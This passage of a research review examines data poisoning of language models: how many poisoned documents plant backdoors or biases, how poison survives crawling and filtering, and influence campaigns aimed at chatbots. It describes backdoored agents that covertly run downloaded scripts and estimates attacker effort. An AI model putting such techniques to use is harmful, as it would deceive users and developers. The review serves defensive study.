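Graf and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 40% to under 15%, but those numbers fit only the highest rate. At 0.001%, the smallest model kept 60% of a much smaller shift, and the two largest kept 14% and 21%. The direction is the same at all three rates, but the exact percentages are less reliable because the scores use only 20 held-out test items per pair of brands and several of the remaining shifts are one to three points.

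Even a small shift can matter in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) put false medical claims into a training set at a rate of 0.001%, equivalent to a million tokens in 100 billion. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

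Medical topics would be a good place to test whether clean text protects a model. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. If clean text dilutes false claims, an attacker should need much less poison to teach the model a falsehood about a rarely mentioned drug than about strokes.

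### Opposite trends with model size

Larger models were more vulnerable in one of these pretraining experiments and less vulnerable in another. The two designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion, rising with size |
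| Poisoned tokens at the 0.1% rate | 100 million at every size | 2.6 to 52 million, rising with size |
| Content of the poison | About 500,000 different documents | 40 passages, repeated |
| Behaviour | Running a command after a trigger | Preferring a brand, with no trigger |
| Effect after post-training, smallest to largest model | Rises from 13.1% to 92.7% (ordinary trigger) | Falls from 7.4 to 2.6 points |

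The amount of poisoned data can't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' largest models were trained on 20 times as much of it as their smallest, which should have made the effect more durable in the largest models.

Some of the apparent effect of model size could come from the smaller models being trained on more clean text relative to their size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 25 for the largest.

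The trigger is probably a bigger part of the explanation. Clean post-training data never contain it, so training on them does little to weaken the response. A preference between brands shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary answers can change it even if none of them mentions the brands. This difference would explain why preferences fade more than backdoors, but not why they fade more in larger models.

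Graf and colleagues questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the poison but the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so some of the apparent loss may come from the preference not carrying over between formats. In the largest model, poison written without conversational labels had no lasting effect (−0.3 points), while poison laid out as a chat left a shift of 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the unlabelled poison left the larger shift, 9.0 points compared with 7.4 for the chat poison. Larger models may tie what they learn more closely to the format they learned it in, but these differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

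The 40 repeated passages are probably not another cause. The test used new passages, and before fine-tuning the large models shifted as much on them as the small ones did, which suggests they had not just memorised the wording without adopting the opinion.

Like Graf and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs without a trigger, including preferences for some of the same brands. But they trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, as Hu and colleagues did. The effect on beliefs showed no clear pattern with model size. So the fall that Graf and colleagues found doesn't seem to be a general property of planted beliefs, and training every size on the same data isn't enough to produce a rise. To separate the causes, someone would have to plant both kinds of behaviour in the same models.

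### Poison in the fine-tuning data

An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data avoids most of the clean training that follows pretraining. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested how model size affects such attacks. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned 25 to 100 examples in each set (0.5% to 2%) and trained each model on the data for five passes.

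The poisoned data trained models in one of three behaviours: helping with harmful requests, expressing a political bias, or writing insecure code under a certain condition. Larger models learned the first two more readily. For harmful requests, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.15 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 (assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual). The trend for insecure code, the only backdoor among the three, was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

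Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger models learned less from the poison than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the family may have an unusually vulnerable small model instead of unusually robust large ones.

An earlier experiment also found that, even within one model family, whether size helps the attacker can depend on the attack. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned samples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. But according to Bowen and colleagues, when the aim was to damage the model's performance in general, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was harmed less than the two smaller ones.

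Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias, but most of the GPT models didn't learn the insecure-code backdoor when given 100 examples or fewer. A backdoor of this kind may need more examples, as one in *SilentCall* did. It made an agent carry out a harmful action alongside the one the user had asked for, without mentioning it, and was never reliable with fewer than 750 examples.

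The threshold of 750 isn't sharp. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer watching the loss couldn't have told which runs had produced a working backdoor.

The evidence that only the number of poisoned examples matters is also weaker than it first appears. The share of successful runs rose overall with the poison rate, from none of 18 below 15% to 21 of 24 above 55%, though it dipped in between. Count and rate mostly rose together in this experiment, so the better evidence for the count is that runs with too few poisoned examples failed even at a poison rate of nearly 50%.

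Clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 were that discreet. With just 795 clean examples, the typical successful model misfired on 94% of ordinary requests. Clean data thus taught the agent when to hold back, which helps an attacker who wants to avoid notice. (Adding clean data also lengthened the training, so the two effects aren't fully separate.)

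The attacker in this scenario publishes the fine-tuned model and controls all of its training data, so a threshold of 750 examples is no obstacle. The threshold would matter more to an outsider trying to slip examples into someone else's data.

### Does the number stay constant?

The near-constant count claim holds that the number of poisoned samples needed is small and that it hardly grows as clean data are added. The first part is false for some harder behaviours. Testing the second requires mixing the same amount of poison into very different amounts of clean text, which few of these experiments do.

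The results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough test. They set the poison as a share of the training text, and their larger models trained on more text, so some pairs of models received nearly the same amount of poison at rates ten times apart. The table shows three such pairs, with the shift towards the attacker's brand in percentage points.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Training tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
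|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before fine-tuning, about ten times as much text made little difference in two of the pairs and reduced the shift by 30% in the third. But when the 65-million-parameter model got a tenth as much poison in the same amount of text, its shift fell from 9.5 to 3.0 points. So the amount of poison predicts the effect on a pretrained model better than the rate does, even for a belief with no trigger. These pairs can't rule out that the larger models compensate for dilution by learning more from each passage.

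After fine-tuning, the same amount of poison had less than half as much effect on the larger model as on the smaller one in every pair. So for beliefs, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for a small model after post-training may not be enough for a larger post-trained model that saw more training data.

For agents, Hu and colleagues ran a few extra tests in which they fixed the number of poisoned documents and gave each model an amount of text suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack's success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). Fixing the number of poisoned documents clearly didn't keep the success rate constant. The rate also didn't rise steadily with model size as it had in the main experiment, which weakens the researchers'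 expectation that much larger models will be at least as vulnerable.

Each of these results comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference. The middle model did better here than in the main experiment, where it was trained on ten times as many poisoned documents and averaged 4.0%. Dilution is another possible reason, since the main experiment used two and a half times as much text.

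With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of model and trigger tested. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because these documents were much shorter. Together they held about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the text in the 100 documents that were too few to make a model produce even gibberish.

The near-constant count is well supported only for simple backdoors. For planted beliefs it roughly holds until post-training, and for agents the results are too noisy to settle the question. A proper test would keep the model and the poison the same, increase the clean data a hundredfold, and measure the attack's success after full post-training in several runs. None of these experiments did that. Developers therefore have no good basis for assuming that 250 documents would be enough to plant a complex behaviour, or that adding clean data would prevent it.

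## Whether an attacker can get the dose into real training data

In the language-model experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to publish it somewhere and wait for a crawler (a program that copies web pages) to pick it up, and the poison then has to survive the developer's clean-up. If most of it is lost along the way, the attack can fail even when the required dose is small.

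### What an outsider could have changed

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to measure how much of a large training set an outsider could change. They studied ten image collections that exist only as lists of web addresses with captions or names attached. Each user of a list has to download the pictures from those addresses, and some of the domain names have since expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each collection, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

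A successful attack needs far fewer pictures. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Because the replaced pictures had to have suitable captions, the researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 for this test. They also bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the collections for signs of a real attack and found none.

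Wikipedia editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism present when it is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an outsider could have got changes into 6.5% of English articles (more than 400,000). The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

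Wikipedia's usefulness to an attacker depends on whether the required dose is a percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the documents couldn't do it even by rewriting all of Wikipedia, but if 250 documents are enough, changing a tiny fraction of its articles would do.

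Some of these weaknesses now have a fix. Six of the image collections publish a digital fingerprint of every picture, and the most popular download program can reject pictures that don't match. But three collections released in 2023, after the researchers' warning, had no fingerprints. The check also throws away a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

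Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting a day before finalising each Wikipedia snapshot, so that it includes editors' corrections. They estimate that this would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

### From a web comment to a training document

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, where an attacker can't easily tell which pages a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. They replaced the comments in offline copies of pages from Common Crawl, then ran the pages through the tools that produced the Dolma 3 dataset. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3.

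| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set therefore needs about

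$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

attempts. That sounds like a lot of posting, but an attempt here means picking a random web page, and most pages have no comments. Of the comments that actually go up, about 4% reach the training set, so 250 inclusions take roughly 6,300 posted comments.

Other parts of the estimate tend to make the attack look easier. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. They didn't measure how many comments a site's spam filter or moderators would remove. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, but a new comment is collected only if the crawler returns while the comment is still up.

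The comments were also very short, averaging 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 such comments in the training set to match those 250 documents, which would take more than six million attempts. The figure of 190,000 is best read as a rough estimate for one kind of comment and one set of filters.

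### What doesn't get through

Anyone can pay to place text on thousands of other people's pages through online advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but the advertisements sat in sealed frames that text extraction can't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

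Another obstacle for an attacker is that some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues did this to pages that had already passed every filter, and checked how much of each of four kinds of poison remained.

| Poison | Share that survives rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claims that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger: the answer | 70.0% |
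| Harmful answers after a trigger: the trigger | 6.7% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |

If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about 16 million attempts, instead of 190,000, for 250 gibberish documents to survive. For claims about brands, the number would rise only to about 290,000. So rewriting defends well against the gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for a small, near-constant dose, but poorly against ordinary persuasive prose. It also seems to work well against rare triggers, because the rewriting model tends to drop strings that make no sense. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often, though Graf and colleagues report similar or lower survival for the alternatives they tried.

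### Campaigns aimed at chatbots

It is fairly easy to find people trying to influence AI models by publishing text. It is much harder to show that the text entered a training set, and harder still to show that it changed a model. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so a chatbot that repeats a published claim may have just looked it up on a page it never trained on. In that case, its developer can fix the problem by blocking the site.

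The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it thinks the network is doing. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers describe corrupting chatbots as only a potential aim. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. The sites publish enormous amounts of material that hardly anyone reads. Pulse-Z cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue count of up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 6,000 in 2024.

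Some of this material has reached the archives that developers train on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Even if a developer's filters discarded 95% of them, 2,000 would remain. Comparing that number with the figure of 250, as press reports often do, is misleading because that figure is for a backdoor that nothing in the clean data contradicts, while claims about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting.

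Nobody has yet shown that Pravda pages changed a trained model. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

The widely reported figures on the Pravda network measure chatbots' answers, which can come from live search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard passage about the data that chatbots retrieve, although its headline attributes the problem to training data.

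Later tests found much lower rates. An audit of four chatbots in April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found that 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. A German broadcaster's analysis, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, counted over 800,000 German-language Pravda articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries. But the rate depends heavily on the questions. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, the British think tank Demos asked five models about outlandish stories from a different Russian front organisation, and 16.6% of the answers used the organisation's material in ways that could serve its propaganda. Demos attributes this to live search as well.

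The April audit attributes the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing. Nearly all the citations came in response to questions about obscure details that only Pravda sites covered. Successful grooming might produce the same pattern, because a small amount of poison in the training data should do the most damage on topics with little clean text. The audit nevertheless treats the pattern as evidence against grooming, on the grounds that a groomed model would cite Pravda sites on all sorts of topics. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to question the models with search switched off.

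### Text that did enter training

One way to check whether a model was trained on a text is to give it the opening and see whether it produces the rest. DFRLab did this with a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama 3.1 405B completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, which probably explains why the model memorised it. The result is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, but a model can memorise an article without stating its claims as fact, and RT presumably wrote this one for human readers rather than to influence models.

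The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab thinks Meta's filters may have removed those pages. Alternatively, the model may have trained on each page once or twice without memorising it. Most pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, were empty in Common Crawl because their text, like the advertisements, loads through scripts.

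The best evidence for the whole chain, from published text to training data to model, comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of the distinctive phrases the researchers tested. Messing, one of the researchers, says newer models do so at substantially higher rates.

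Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text also pushed the answers in that direction, but less. The researchers think the state's influence on models has so far been unintentional. The state's text also amounts to thousands of times more than 250 documents, so this case shows that published text can shape models but provides little evidence about small doses.

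### Paid campaigns and public calls

Other campaigns openly try to influence chatbots. In 2025 the firm Clock Tower X, run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, began publishing websites under a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government. The contract calls for "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", and Parscale confirmed that he was trying to influence chatbots, as the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports.

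A Drop Site News article, republished by the Quincy Institute as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), says the Israeli-funded campaign to influence chatbots is working, based on experts' review of its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. The firm hired for the campaign also claimed success but declined to provide data. Its contract includes monthly search-engine optimisation, so changes in chatbot answers could easily come from live search rather than from training data. A second Israeli-funded project, described in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, is aimed primarily at search.

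Some people want to do general damage to models. Futurism reports that Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI crawlers will find them. This is evidence only of an attempt. General damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data, so such a campaign would need far more text than a backdoor does. The decoy pages offered by the internet company Cloudflare, which Schneier describes in *AI Data Poisoning*, are meant to waste crawlers' time rather than poison a model.

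In at least one deliberate experiment, researchers published information about a disease they had made up, and chatbots then described it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. An invented disease is a complete data void because no genuine source mentions it. But we can't tell from the chatbots' answers alone whether they had trained on the fake material or just found it online.

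As of December 2026, there are several documented attempts to poison training data and good evidence that state media reaches training sets, but no deliberate campaign has been publicly shown to have changed a model through its training data. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

### What a small, fixed dose demands of a filter

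Suppose 0.001% of the documents a developer collects are poisoned. In a training set of 155 million documents, about the size of the largest one Souly and colleagues used, that is 1,550 documents. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, the developer could ignore the poisoned documents. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents instead, and 100 are too few to succeed, a filter has to catch 94% of the poisoned documents to get down to 100. In a training set of 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 9 billion documents, the same share is 90,000 poisoned documents, and the filter has to catch 99.9% of them.

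In this example, the filter has to catch a larger share of the poison as the training set grows, because the amount of poison grows with it. If an attacker can only ever place 1,000 documents, a filter that catches just over 90% of them stops the attack, however large the training set is.

Spot checks are almost useless at these levels. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, a person who reads 10,000 at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing even one. But developers can tolerate many false alarms from a pretraining filter, because they already throw away most of what they crawl and lose little by discarding another few per cent of clean pages.

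The filters that Graf and colleagues tested hardly distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones. They passed 7.2% of pages with real comments and 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones, because they evaluate the whole page and a short comment barely changes it. A stricter filter of this kind removes clean and poisoned pages in similar proportions, so it leaves the poison rate about the same but reduces the number of poisoned documents. That helps if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed rate, unless the developer crawls more pages to make up the loss.

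Attackers can also run public filters on their own text. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds based on the filters' output, but the comments didn't become significantly more likely to survive filtering. This is probably another result of filtering whole pages, since better wording can't keep a comment in the data if the filter rejects its page anyway.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, also made no difference to whether the comments survived. They sit on otherwise different pages, which don't count as duplicates. Removing repeated passages within pages might work better against copied comments, and would also limit memorisation of articles like the one from RT. It wouldn't stop an attacker who varies the text, as Hu and colleagues did by generating their poison from thousands of topics and dozens of styles.

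Filtering text by where it comes from is more promising when the attacker owns the site. A developer can drop the known Pravda sites with a blocklist. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them among Wikipedia's sources, and copied text is harder to trace than links. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of such sites would miss the rest. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest stripping them out, filtering them separately from the rest of the page, or treating pages where anyone can post as less trustworthy. If a developer could reliably remove 99% of comments, an attacker would need 19 million attempts to get 250 comments included.

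### Checks on the finished model

If a developer misses the poison in the training data, ordinary tests of the trained agent won't reveal a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, because their poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones. Searching inputs for suspicious strings doesn't help much either when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

Monitoring what the model does is probably a better defense. Whatever the trigger, the backdoored agent had to download a script from the internet and run it. A system that blocks such commands, or asks the user first, would stop this attack whether the attacker had planted 250 documents or 500,000. By contrast, an attacker can in principle beat a filter that catches 99% of the poison by planting a hundred times as much.

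It works only if the harmful action is recognisable. Insecure code can look much like ordinary code, and a chatbot that slightly prefers one brand never gives an obviously wrong answer. To find a bias like that, a developer has to suspect the topic, then compare many answers about it with those of a model that wasn't trained on the same text.
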